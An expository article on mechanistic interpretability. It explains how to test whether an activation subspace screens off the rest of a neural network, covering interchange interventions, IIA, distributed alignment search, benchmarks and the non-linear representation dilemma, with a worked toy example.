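# Measuring how completely an activation subspace screens off the rest of a neural network

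## What it means for a subspace to screen off the rest of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour by the causal mechanisms inside it, spend much of their effort on finding where in those activations a given piece of information sits. They might typically propose that a few directions in a language model's activations carry the grammatical number of the subject, and that the model uses them to choose between "walk" and "walks". This implies that those directions matter for the choice of verb form and that nothing else does, so anyone who knows the values along them can ignore the remaining activations. If nothing else matters, the directions "screen off" the rest of the network. Any influence on the output, or information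 about the variable (here, the subject's number), that lies outside them is called leakage.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, the property of the input that the vehicle represents. The word "feature", common in this literature, can obscure this distinction. Screening off concerns vehicles, so a set of directions can screen off the rest of the network while representing something other than what its discoverers had in mind.

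### Activations, sites and subspaces

Most current language models are transformers, which keep one vector of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) and update it layer by layer. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the name residual stream for this vector. The stream begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes an update f(x) from the current vector x and adds it, giving x + f(x); attention layers also use the vectors at other positions. A final linear map converts the last vector into scores for the possible next tokens. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, a quantity that enters early stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. *Talking Heads*, a study of a mechanism in two language models, found features in low-rank subspaces of the stream, meaning along a handful of directions,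 where later layers read them.

A site is a place where a researcher reads or changes activations, such as one layer at one token position. Let h be the vector at the site. The candidate subspace S consists of all combinations of a few chosen directions. Take perpendicular directions of unit length that span S and make them the columns of a matrix P. Then

h_S = PPᵀh and h_R = h − PPᵀh.

The vector h_S is the projection of h onto S, and h_R is its projection onto the orthogonal complement R, the space of all directions at right angles to S. The two parts add up to h. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this split, between a "concept subspace" and its orthogonal complement, to study grammatical number and gender.

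Subspaces are defined by directions rather than single neurons because a network can encode a variable along a direction that spans several neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network that has two hidden units and computes the logical "and" of two inputs, coded 0 and 1. Its first layer rotates the input pair by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the two hidden values sum to more than 1.8. Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) but overwrite the first hidden unit with the value it takes on (1, 1). If that unit carried the first input, the output should become "true". But the hidden values are now 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so the output stays "false". If we instead undo the rotation, replace the first coordinate with its value on (1, 1), and rotate again, the output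 becomes "true". Each input is encoded along its own direction, which involves both hidden units.

The replacement in this example is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. It takes a base input, which the network is processing, and a source input, from which the researcher copies activations. To interchange S alone, replace the base vector h_b by

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b),

where h_s is the source vector at the same site. This changes the S part and leaves the R part as it was. One can equally interchange R and leave S alone. Ablation replaces a part of the activation by a constant, usually zero or its average over many inputs. Resampling replaces it by its value on a randomly drawn input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe patching, ablation, concept erasure and several related methods in one formal language, where each intervention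 swaps the rule that normally sets a variable for another rule. Seen that way, interchange, ablation and resampling differ only in the values they put in, though those values can matter a good deal.

### Two definitions of screening off

The term comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who used it in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out, an event C screens off A from B when

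p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) · p(B | C).

A falling barometer and a storm are correlated because a drop in air pressure tends to produce both. Once we know the pressure has dropped, the barometer reading doesn't help us predict a storm any better. A storm is just as likely if the barometer sticks and its mercury doesn't fall.

For a network with output y, S screens off R when P(y | s, r) = P(y | s), where s and r are the activation's values in S and R. Someone who knows s then predicts y no better after learning r. Checking this requires only a record of activations and outputs over many prompts. Papineau makes the general point that "controlling" for a quantity in this sense means looking at the right conditional probabilities and requires no experiment.

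Researchers who propose that R can be ignored usually mean something stronger, namely that the output would stay the same if R were different. Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, draw exactly this contrast. Informational irrelevance means that finding out X leaves beliefs about Y as they were, given knowledge of Z. Causal irrelevance means that changing X leaves Y as it was, given that Z stays fixed. In the causal definition an experimenter sets the values of X and Z and does not wait to observe them. For a deterministic network it comes down to

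y(s, r) = y(s, r′) for every s, r and r′.

This is the interventional sense of screening off: with S fixed, setting the rest to other values leaves the output unchanged.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, arrives at nearly the same notion by asking how a coarse description can explain anything when a finer one exists. Once the temperature and a few other thermodynamic variables of a gas are fixed, further changes in the positions and momenta of its molecules make almost no difference to its large-scale behaviour. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance and presents it as a generalisation of screening off. Irrelevance, he adds, always holds relative to a chosen effect. The same qualification applies to networks. For example, the complement of a grammatical-number subspace might have no influence on whether the verb is singular or plural but still determine which verb appears.

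The interventional definition does not specify which values r′ to try. Woodward considers only changes in the fine detail that are consistent with the coarse variables, a natural restriction for a gas, because the state of its molecules determines its temperature. S and R are perpendicular, so any value of one is geometrically compatible with any value of the other, but real inputs may not produce every combination. Guerner and colleagues define a "counterfactual" distribution in which the two parts vary independently, and they accept that it gives weight to combinations the model never produces on its own. A network's response to such combinations may reveal little about its ordinary operation. But if r changes only when s does, a test limited to natural combinations cannot vary r while holding s fixed.

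A claim of screening off must also specify which downstream parts of the network recompute after an intervention. Galles and Pearl give an example in which changing X has no effect on Y because an intermediate variable W changes along with X and offsets it. When W is held constant, changing X does affect Y. Their strict definition therefore requires that X make no difference to Y whatever else the experimenter holds fixed. In a network, W could be a component in a later layer that responds to R and compensates for it. The complement would then appear to have no effect when all later layers recompute freely, but its effect would appear when a researcher freezes that component.

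### The complement and the paths around the site

With S fixed, the output can still vary for two reasons. The complement of S at the same site may affect it, or the input may reach the output by a path that bypasses the site. For example, if the site is one token position, attention in later layers can still use information from all the other positions.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) defines a cut as a site whose activations determine the output, given what the base and source runs share, such as the weights. It counts all token positions of one layer together as a complete cut, provided that the two inputs have the same length and align position by position. The readout, which is the output of the last block at the last position, is also a complete cut, because only a normalisation step and the map to token scores come after it. A partial cut is a proper part of a layer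 that some paths bypass. The usual example is the single position in one layer that most published studies patch.

Their running example shows the difference. Two movie reviews differ in an adjective and a verb, and a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, judges the sentiment. Copying a whole layer from the source run into the base run reproduces the source run's output exactly, by a short theorem. Copying the layer 2 activation at either word alone moves the answer only about half as far, because the output still depends on the other word, whose activation comes from the base run.

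If R is inert at a complete cut, where S and R together make up the whole state, the output depends on s alone, so S also screens off R in the observational sense. This inference can fail at a partial cut, because another token position may hold a copy of r that influences the output. In that case, r helps predict the output even when s is known, although changing r at the site has no effect.

A result by Galles and Pearl helps explain why cuts are easy to identify and inert complements are not. They call a causal model stable if its irrelevances survive any change to the individual functions, so long as each function keeps the same arguments. In a stable model, X is irrelevant to Y given Z exactly when Z lies on every directed path from X to Y. Complete cuts meet this condition whatever the weights, because the wiring diagram shows that all paths go through them. But no wiring diagram separates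 S from R, since both enter the next layer through the same weight matrices. Whether R has any influence depends on the trained values of those weights, so researchers have to measure it.

### Four claims about one subspace

A statement that S "represents" a variable can amount to any of the following, and authors do not always specify which they have tested.

- S is enough for the behaviour: setting S to its value on another input gives the behaviour that the variable's new value calls for.
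- The complement is inert: with S fixed, changes in R leave the output alone.
- S carries nothing but the variable.
- The complement does not feed back into S at a later layer or time step.

S can be insufficient to determine the output even when its complement has no effect. Suppose the output is z = 2s + 3q, where s is the component in S, q sits at another token position, and the two vary independently between +1 and −1. The complement at the site of s has no effect on z, but the sign of z always matches q, so changing s never flips it. Sufficiency also differs from necessity, which concerns the damage caused by removing S. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports separate scores for the two in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture from the transformer. Circuits found with sparse autoencoders, which break activations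 into many rarely active features, scored 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. Circuits found with probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to the activations, scored 0.55 and 0.42. The study concludes that no single circuit is sufficient in isolation.

Even if S passes these tests, it may carry more than the variable. For example, if S is the whole activation at a complete cut, the complement is empty, so S is trivially sufficient and nothing remains to leak, but S contains everything the network retains about the input. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) describes the same problem in neuroscience. One test for whether a network represents its own uncertainty is to train a module to combine two sensory cues, freeze it, and graft it into a larger network that receives a third cue. If the larger network combines all three optimally, the module seems to encode the uncertainty.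 But a "copycat" module that just passes its inputs along does equally well, so the paper proposes requiring minimal sufficiency, which means the module must carry enough information and no more than that.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues found something similar in a language model they trained to decide whether one sentence entails another. One subspace passed their interchange test perfectly as a representation of the relation between two words, for instance that "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the subspace broke up into representations of the two words, so it represented the words rather than the relation between them. In a second network, trained to compare two pairs of objects for equality, the corresponding subspaces did not break up in this way.

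Researchers most easily overlook the claim about feedback, because it concerns what happens after the site. A later layer receives S and R together and may add to the S directions an amount that depends on r. Suppose it produces s′ = s + 0.3r and the output depends on s′ alone. Changing r at the first site then changes the output. But if the researcher holds the S directions fixed at both layers, r appears to have no effect, even though it normally helps set s′. In models that work in successive steps, r can also leave the current output unchanged but alter s at the next step.

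The directions may also change from step to step. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examines latent reasoning models, which carry out intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of written words. It identifies the subspace with the most causal influence at each step and compares the subspaces of neighbouring steps on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). On a task of following links in a graph, three of the models kept highly stable subspaces, while another model's subspace went through nearly perpendicular rotations early on before settling down. On arithmetic, the subspaces were less stable overall, and that of CODI, one of the models that had been stable on the graph task, rotated strongly from step to step. When the subspace rotates like this, a direction in the complement at one step can be in the influential subspace at the next, so a result for one step can't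 be assumed to hold for the others.

Guerner and colleagues also list four properties that a good concept subspace should have, but these concern information and only partly match the four claims above. Encapsulation requires S to preserve all the information about the concept, which corresponds to S being enough. Containment requires S to hold nothing else, which corresponds to S carrying only the variable. Erasure requires the complement to contain no information about the concept. It resembles inertness but differs from it, because a network may hold information that it never uses. Stability requires the complement to keep the information unrelated to the concept, and matches none of the four claims. None of their properties corresponds to feedback.

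### A small network with a redundant copy

A network with two activations is enough to pull the observational and interventional definitions apart. Its input is +1 or −1, equally often. At its only site it sets both s and r to the value of the input, so s and r are always equal. The output is

z = 2s + 0.5r,

and the network's answer is the sign of z. The candidate subspace S is the s axis, and the complement R is the r axis. No path leads around the site, which is therefore a complete cut. On input +1 the output is 2.5, and on input −1 it is −2.5.

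Without intervention, z = 2.5s on every input. The value of r adds no information about z once s is known, so S screens off R in Reichenbach's sense. But if we intervene on input +1 by setting r to −1 while keeping s at +1, the output falls from 2.5 to 1.5, so S does not screen off R in the interventional sense.

More data would not help the observer. The same records fit z = 2.5s, in which r has no effect, z = 2.5r, in which s has no effect, and every other weighted sum of s and r whose weights add up to 2.5. Jalaldoust and Zabeh (2025), in *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality*, address the same problem in the brain, where waves of activity across populations of neurons correlate with behaviour but might only accompany the spikes of individual cells. They cite a general theorem of causal inference that no amount of observational data can settle such a question without assumptions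 about the causal structure or suitably designed experiments. They also derive a condition under which a variable can be dropped from a causal model without weakening its explanations, but this condition too presupposes knowledge of the causal structure.

Woodward's qualification about the chosen effect also applies here. After the change in r, the output is 1.5, which is still positive, so R influences z but is inert with respect to the network's answer. The other three claims hold in this network. Copying s alone from an input of the opposite sign flips the answer, s contains only the input's sign, and r has no later layer to feed back into.

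A redundant copy is the standard hard case because the observational evidence supports "S screens off R" and "R screens off S" equally well. By a rule of probability that Galles and Pearl list as the intersection axiom, if z is independent of r given s, and independent of s given r, then z is independent of both, which would be absurd here. But the rule doesn't apply to a perfect copy, because it requires every combination of values to have nonzero probability, and the combination s = +1, r = −1 never occurs.

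The causal version of the rule does not need that condition. In Galles and Pearl's example, if a rat's diet has no effect on tumour growth while exercise stays constant, and exercise has no effect while diet stays constant, then changing both together has no effect either. In the small network, changing s and r together moves z from 2.5 to −2.5, so the rule implies that at least one of them must affect z while the other stays fixed, and in fact both do.

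Copies also mean that there may be no unique subspace that carries a variable. In the small network, the answer stays correct when either r or s alone is set to zero. When s is zero, this is because 0.5r has the right sign. *ApproxBrain* (2026) similarly reports that in simulated neural circuits, including one for walking, several different subsets of neurons are each enough to produce the behaviour within the permitted error.

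An ablation can mislead when a variable is spread over many directions. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) studies networks that make decisions about either motion or colour, with 256-dimensional activations, and uses linear regression to find the single axis that best predicts each task variable. Removing those axes lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%. Removing a larger subspace, chosen because it was sufficient for the motion task, lowered accuracy by about 39% on motion decisions and less than 4% on colour decisions. Although the single axis was an excellent predictor of the variable, removing it had little effect because the network relied on activity that extended well beyond it.

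Some copies come from the data rather than the network. Guerner and colleagues construct an example in which the verb "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The identity of the verb then reveals its number, even if the network encodes identity and number in perpendicular directions. A wider range of sentences would break that correlation. In the small network, both activations are copies of the same input, so no choice of inputs can break their correlation, and only an intervention can set them to different values.

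## Interchange-intervention accuracy

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often a network's answer changes as a hypothesis predicts when a researcher swaps only the candidate subspace. The hypothesis is a high-level model, a short program that computes a variable V from the input and then the answer from V, sometimes with other variables. For the small network with activations s and r, the program could set V to the sign of the input and return V as the answer.

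### One interchange and the formula

Each trial needs a base input x_b and a source input x_s, and goes through six steps.

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the activation vectors h_b and h_s at the site.
2. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix Q whose first k rows are the directions that span S. The first k entries of each rotated vector now describe its S part, and the other entries describe its R part.
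3. Replace the first k entries of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Multiply by the inverse of Q to return to the network's own coordinates. The result is the vector h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b) from the definition of an interchange.
5. Let the later layers recompute from the altered vector, and record the answer.
6. Run the program on the base input with V set to the value it takes on the source input, and check whether the two answers agree.

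For a set D of such pairs,

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ [ N(x_b; S ← x_s) = A(x_b; V ← x_s) ],

where N is the network's answer after the swap, A is the program's prediction, and the bracket counts 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. Geiger and colleagues define the sum over every possible pair of inputs, and over larger combinations when several variables take their values from different sources. In practice researchers draw a sample.

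With +1 as the base input and −1 as the source, the small network's activation vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). S is already a coordinate axis, so no rotation is necessary, and the swap gives (−1, 1). The output is z = 2(−1) + 0.5(1) = −1.5, so the answer is −1, as the program predicts. Exchanging the two inputs gives z = +1.5 and the answer +1, again as predicted. When base and source are the same, the swap changes nothing, so the answers agree. IIA is therefore 100%.

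### Which leakage lowers the score

The complement R keeps its base value throughout. When the two inputs have different answers, R still favours the old answer while S favours the new one, so a strong enough complement can override the swap. If the network computed z = 2s + 3r, the same swap would give z = +1 and leave the answer unchanged. IIA would drop to 50% because only the trivial trials would pass.

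A weaker complement has no such effect, because IIA counts only the final answer. In the original network, the swap moves z from 2.5 to −1.5, while swapping the whole activation moves it to −2.5. S therefore carries 4 of the 5 units of the total effect, or 80%, and the remaining 20% leaks through R without lowering the score. More generally, if z = αs + γr with positive weights, the swap flips the answer exactly when α is larger than γ. IIA jumps from 50% to 100% as S's share of the effect passes one half, so it is the same for a share of 51% as for 99%. In a language model the rise is more gradual, because the model is closer to undecided on some prompts than on others, but a perfect score can still occur with a good deal of leakage.

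The 50% in this example is a floor, because trials on which the program predicts no change will pass even if S has no influence. If these trials make up a fraction p of the pairs, an irrelevant subspace scores p, so an IIA of 0.7 might be impressive or worthless depending on p. A low score is also hard to interpret by itself. There may be leakage at the site, S may not carry V, the program may be wrong, or, at a partial cut, a path around the site may preserve the old answer.

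### Swapping the complement instead

A companion test helps to separate these explanations. It keeps S at its base value and copies everything else at the site from the source:

h_b + (I − PPᵀ)(h_s − h_b),

where I is the identity matrix. If S screens off R, the output should stay where it was. In the network with z = 2s + 3r, this swap takes z from 5 to −1 and flips the answer, which identifies the complement as the reason for the low IIA. If the old answer survived because of a path around the site, swapping the complement would leave it alone.

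In the original network, the complement swap lowers z by 1 but does not change the answer, so a researcher who scores only answers would conclude that R has no effect. Because the 20% appears only in z, the companion test has to use a graded output to detect what IIA misses.

The two effects add up to the total here (4 + 1 = 5) because the network is linear after the site, but they need not otherwise. Suppose a later layer outputs the larger of the two activations, z = max(s, r). On base input +1 with source −1, swapping either activation alone changes nothing because the other is still +1. On base input −1 with source +1, either swap flips the answer. Over all four pairs, IIA is 75%, and the complement swap leaves the answer unchanged 75% of the time. But someone who used only positive base inputs would find that neither swap alone has any effect, although s and r together determine the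 output.

### How DAS finds the subspace

Researchers at first chose groups of neurons by hand, or searched through many groups for the one with the highest IIA. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, instead learns the rotation matrix Q by gradient descent. It starts from a random rotation, performs swaps on training pairs, and computes a cross-entropy loss that falls as the network gives more probability to the answer the program predicts. Each step adjusts Q to reduce the loss while keeping Q orthogonal. The network's weights stay fixed, so any improvement comes from the choice of directions.

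The same procedure works with other targets. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, used it to learn two subspaces. Swapping one favours answers from another category, such as a sport when the question asked for a city, while swapping the other favours a different answer within the same category.

DAS leaves the dimension k to the researcher. At a site with 1,024 dimensions, a thorough search would require a separate run for every k from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this search with Boundless DAS, which learns the boundaries of the subspace along with the rotation. Coordinate i of the rotated vector gets a weight

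m_i = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper boundaries, and β is a temperature. The intervention mixes the two runs, setting each coordinate to (1 − m_i) times its base value plus m_i times its source value. With boundaries at 0 and 10 and β = 5, coordinate 15 still takes about a quarter of its value from the source. With β = 0.5 it takes almost none. Training lowers β gradually, so the boundaries are soft enough to move at first and end up nearly sharp. For the final evaluation Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1, which gives an ordinary linear subspace.

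### The founding studies

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a hierarchical equality task. The input consists of four objects w, x, y and z, and the answer is "true" if w = x and y = z, or if neither equality holds. They trained a three-layer network with 16 units per layer until it solved the task perfectly, and then tested whether it computes the two equalities as intermediate steps. In the first layer, IIA was 0.88 with one dimension for each equality, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. The best groups of neurons found by brute-force search reached only 0.60. IIA stayed near chance level (0.50) for an alternative program that stores the identity of the first object.

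The 100% result is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it may appear. It is the best of three runs and was measured on the pairs used for training. With eight dimensions for each of two variables, the subspaces also fill the whole 16-dimensional layer, leaving no unassigned directions through which information could leak. The scores for one and two dimensions are arguably more informative. The location also matters, since by the third layer even eight dimensions gave an accuracy of 0.50.

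As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, apparently because a large random layer contains enough accidental structure to exploit.

Wu and colleagues then applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model. Alpaca had to say yes only if an item's price fell between two given amounts, and its accuracy was 0.85. The researchers compared four programs that all solve this task. One checks whether the price is above the lower bound, another checks both bounds separately, a third measures the distance from the midpoint of the range, and the last treats the range as a single unit. IIA matched or exceeded Alpaca's own accuracy for the first two programs but peaked at about 0.72 for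 the other two.

A wrong hypothesis can score 0.72 partly because its floor, the score with a random rotation in place of the learned one, is higher. The floor is about 0.60 for the two rejected programs and about 0.50 for the two boundary programs, because fewer of the rejected programs' swaps call for a different answer. The rejected programs cover only about half the distance from their floor to the model's accuracy, while the boundary programs cover all of it. Wu and colleagues note that IIA can occasionally exceed task accuracy, since a swap may put the model in a better state than the one it reached by itself.

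### Checking that other variables stay unchanged

A swap that produces the right answer might also change much else. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark to measure this, using entities with several attributes, such as cities with a country, a language and a continent. Suppose S is meant to carry the continent. The researcher asks the model which continent Paris is in, but replaces the value of S with its value from a prompt about Tokyo. The answer should change to Asia. After the same swap, the model should still answer that people in Paris speak French.

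The Cause score is the share of trials in which a question about the target attribute gets the source's value. The Iso score is the share in which a question about another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over the other attributes. Then

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso).

For two cities that differ in every attribute, swapping the entire activation could achieve a Cause of 1 but would have an Iso near 0, and leaving it unchanged would give the reverse. Both average about 0.5, so only higher scores are meaningful. Huang and colleagues caution that a perfect score may be impossible for a given model, because it may not store two attributes separately. Country and continent could be especially hard to separate, because a city's country also determines its continent. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses the same average.

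Cause tests whether S is enough for the behaviour, and Iso tests whether S carries anything besides the variable. Neither tests whether the complement is inert. A subspace could have a perfect Disentangle score even if R contained a weaker copy of the continent, like r in the small network. RAVEL's score can therefore supplement the complement swap but not replace it.

Subspaces trained for different explanations can also score well on the same prompts. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied how models choose a pronoun for a person, such as a technician the text has called "they". They considered three explanations: the model retrieves the pronoun bound to that person, repeats the most recent pronoun, or follows the stereotype for the occupation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the subspaces trained for each explanation scored at least 0.82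 on all three diagnostic datasets. To check whether the subspaces were distinct, they froze each one and tested it on data designed to isolate the other explanations. In Gemma-2-9B, the recency subspace scored 0.99 on the recency data and 0.12 and 0.00 on the other two sets. The binding and stereotype subspaces tended to do well or badly on the same data across models, and Trinley and colleagues conclude that these two overlap.

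### Current benchmark practice

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods, standardises the pairs as well as the score. It fixes one set of source inputs for each base input, keeps only examples the model answers correctly, and holds back a private test set. It uses sources for which rival hypotheses predict different answers. For example, a multiple-choice base question might label its options A to D, while the source question labels them Q to T and its correct option is the second, R. The swap should then produce B if S carries the position of the correct option, and R if S carries the answer letter itself.

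For two-digit addition, the variable is the carry from the ones column. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing only the base's carry of 1 with the source's carry of 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32. For RAVEL's city attributes, half the base prompts ask about the attribute that the swap targets and half ask about another, so IIA on this set works much like the Disentangle score.

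*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the same benchmark. The one team that entered the track for locating variables extended DAS with non-linear components during training. The table gives percentage scores for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The first three columns of scores are baselines from Mueller and colleagues, and the last is the competition entry.

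| Variable | Whole activation | Selected neurons | DAS | DAS with non-linear training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter (multiple choice) | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 94 (100) | 95 (100) |
| Answer position (multiple choice) | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 77 (91) | 81 (94) |
| Carried one (addition) | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) | – |
| Continent of a city | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 75 (83) | 83 (89) |
| Country of a city | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 70 (78) |
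| Language of a city | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) |

DAS beats selections of individual neurons on every variable here, but it is the only one of the three baselines that learns its directions from the program's predictions. Mueller and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons. Scores for the carried-one variable are modest for Llama and at chance for Gemma-2 2B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have such a variable, or may encode it non-linearly.

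The benchmark scores one task, indirect object identification, by mean squared error instead of by counting answers. In this task, a sentence mentions two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The benchmark measures the model's preference between the two names as a difference in output scores and compares it with the preference that the program predicts. A leak of 20% would show up in this error but not in IIA.

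*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) scored longer answers. It applied DAS to arithmetic in Gemma4-12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time, and counted a swap as successful only if the model produced the complete target number. Swaps in 22-dimensional subspaces of a 3,840-dimensional site succeeded in 69.3% to 86.2% of cases, depending on the operation and on whether the problem was given as text or as an image. The paper then split each subspace into nine directions that the output layer uses to choose a digit and 13 that it cannot read. For numbers with the same first digit, swapping only the 13 left the digit being written unchanged but changed the next digit to the source's in 77.6% of cases. A researcher who scored only the first digit could easily have treated those 13 directions as part of an inert complement.

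### The non-linear representation dilemma

All of these methods represent S as a set of directions at the moment of the swap. But the general theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a program counts as a simplified description of a network, allows any alignment map. An alignment map is a one-to-one translation of the activations into new coordinates that the researcher can reverse after the swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves from five premises that, without a restriction on the map, a perfect match exists between essentially any network and any program for the task.

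1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite strings is.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues show that this holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding.
3. At every layer, each possible answer results from at least one activation vector. This can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.
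4. The network has enough neurons, computed in a suitable order, to give each variable in the program its own.
5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the program when nobody intervenes.

The second premise means that a map can compute any function of the input from the activations, including the value of any variable in the program. The third means that every answer the program predicts after a swap has an activation vector that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore translate each swapped combination into a vector that produces the required answer. Countability leaves enough unused vectors for this, and the fifth premise covers the runs without a swap.

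The small network shows how little this depends on the network itself. With r as the candidate, swapping it alone never flips the answer, so IIA is 50%. Now suppose a map leaves (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the only activations that real inputs produce, unchanged. It sends the swapped combination (1, −1) to the activation (−1, −2), where z = −3, and (−1, 1) to (1, 2), where z = 3. One can extend this to a one-to-one map of the whole plane. Swapping the second coordinate now flips the answer every time, so IIA is 100%, although the network hasn't changed and r affects its output as weakly as before. The base value of the complement no longer prevents the flip, because the map determines which activation each swapped combination produces.

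The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that it can be learned from data, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can. They repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with two kinds of map, orthogonal maps and reversible neural networks. With orthogonal maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as it had for Geiger and colleagues. With the non-linear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent finding about where the network stores the two equalities disappeared. The most complex map still reached more than 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

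They found the same on indirect object identification with Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Non-linear maps achieved near-perfect IIA on untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The untrained models can't do the task, which violates the theorem's fifth premise, so the theorem doesn't cover this result. The most likely explanation is that the maps learned the task. They did not generalise to sentences with unfamiliar names, which suggests memorisation.

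Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. If researchers allow complex maps, a high IIA may reflect the map more than the network, but if they don't, they may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly. The same problem came up earlier with probes, since a powerful classifier can learn a property from the activations whether or not the network uses it. Arad and colleagues raise this concern about the competition entry and ask for further checks that its features belong to the model.

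### The case for linear maps

An orthogonal map must form the swapped vector by adding the source's S part to the base's R part, so it can't be fitted to send an unfamiliar combination to a convenient activation. This makes the swap a meaningful test of whether the complement counteracts the change. Linear subspaces also suit transformers because each component reads the residual stream through a weight matrix. The next layer can directly use a variable that lies along a few directions, whereas a variable encoded nonlinearly would need further processing first.

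Sutter and colleagues found that, in the largest Pythia model they tested, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored near 100% from the start. They say this inclines them towards linearity, but that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

However, a network that computes non-linear functions may not encode its variables along straight directions, and several studies have found variables that aren't encoded this way. A low linear IIA could therefore reflect a poor choice of map rather than leakage. Concluding that a variable is linearly encoded is also somewhat circular when the method can find only linear encodings. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps too sometimes scored above the model's task accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task.

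Linearity does not exclude spurious matches either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. Let g be this neuron's activation, −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and let n be the activation along a direction that sets the verb's number, −1 for singular and +1 for plural. "The man" gives (g, n) = (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1). Swapping n alone does nothing, since both subjects are singular. But suppose S is the diagonal halfway between the two directions. The difference between the inputs is (4, 0), and its projection onto the diagonal is (2, 2). Adding this to the base, "the man", gives (0, 1), so the verb becomes plural. The swap makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number, even though the model never uses the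 gender neuron.

A rotation can transfer at most half of the difference in g to n, so this works only if the inputs differ widely along the unused direction. Other linear maps don't have this limit, because they can read along one direction and write along another. With maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found spurious features of this kind in real models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Their example uses a direction active in normal operation, unlike the disputed cases where a swap acts through a dormant pathway.

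My reading of these results would be too strong if it treated linearity as a proven fact about networks.

A reported IIA depends on the assumed restriction to linear maps, much as it depends on the choice of pairs.

### IIA as a function of dimension

Even with a linear map, a large enough S can pass trivially. If S is the whole activation at a complete cut, the swap makes the network give the source's answer, so IIA is 100% whenever the program also predicts that answer, as it always does in the small network. The whole activation scores badly on most variables in the table above only because Mueller and colleagues chose sources that also differ from the base in variables the swap should leave alone. When the sources don't differ in this way, IIA needs to be reported against the dimension of S.

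The founding study shows the typical shape of such a curve, in which a small subspace achieves most of the score and further dimensions add little. Geiger and colleagues used a version of the BERT language model trained to judge entailment, with 768 dimensions at the site. They obtained 0.96 with 64 dimensions for each of two variables, 0.99 with 128 and 1.00 with 256. Juan and colleagues chose their 22 dimensions from a similar sweep, as the smallest size they tested that kept at least 90% of the IIA they got with 32.

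A random subspace of the same size is a useful baseline. If the network is linear after the site, a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional site carries on average k/d of the total effect. That is about 0.6% for 22 out of 3,840 dimensions, but half for a random direction in the small network. Half is also the threshold for flipping the answer, so exactly half of all directions in the plane have an IIA of 100%, namely those between about −15 and 75 degrees from the s axis, measured towards the r axis. A perfect score in the small network is therefore weak evidence, because a random direction has a 50% chance of getting one.

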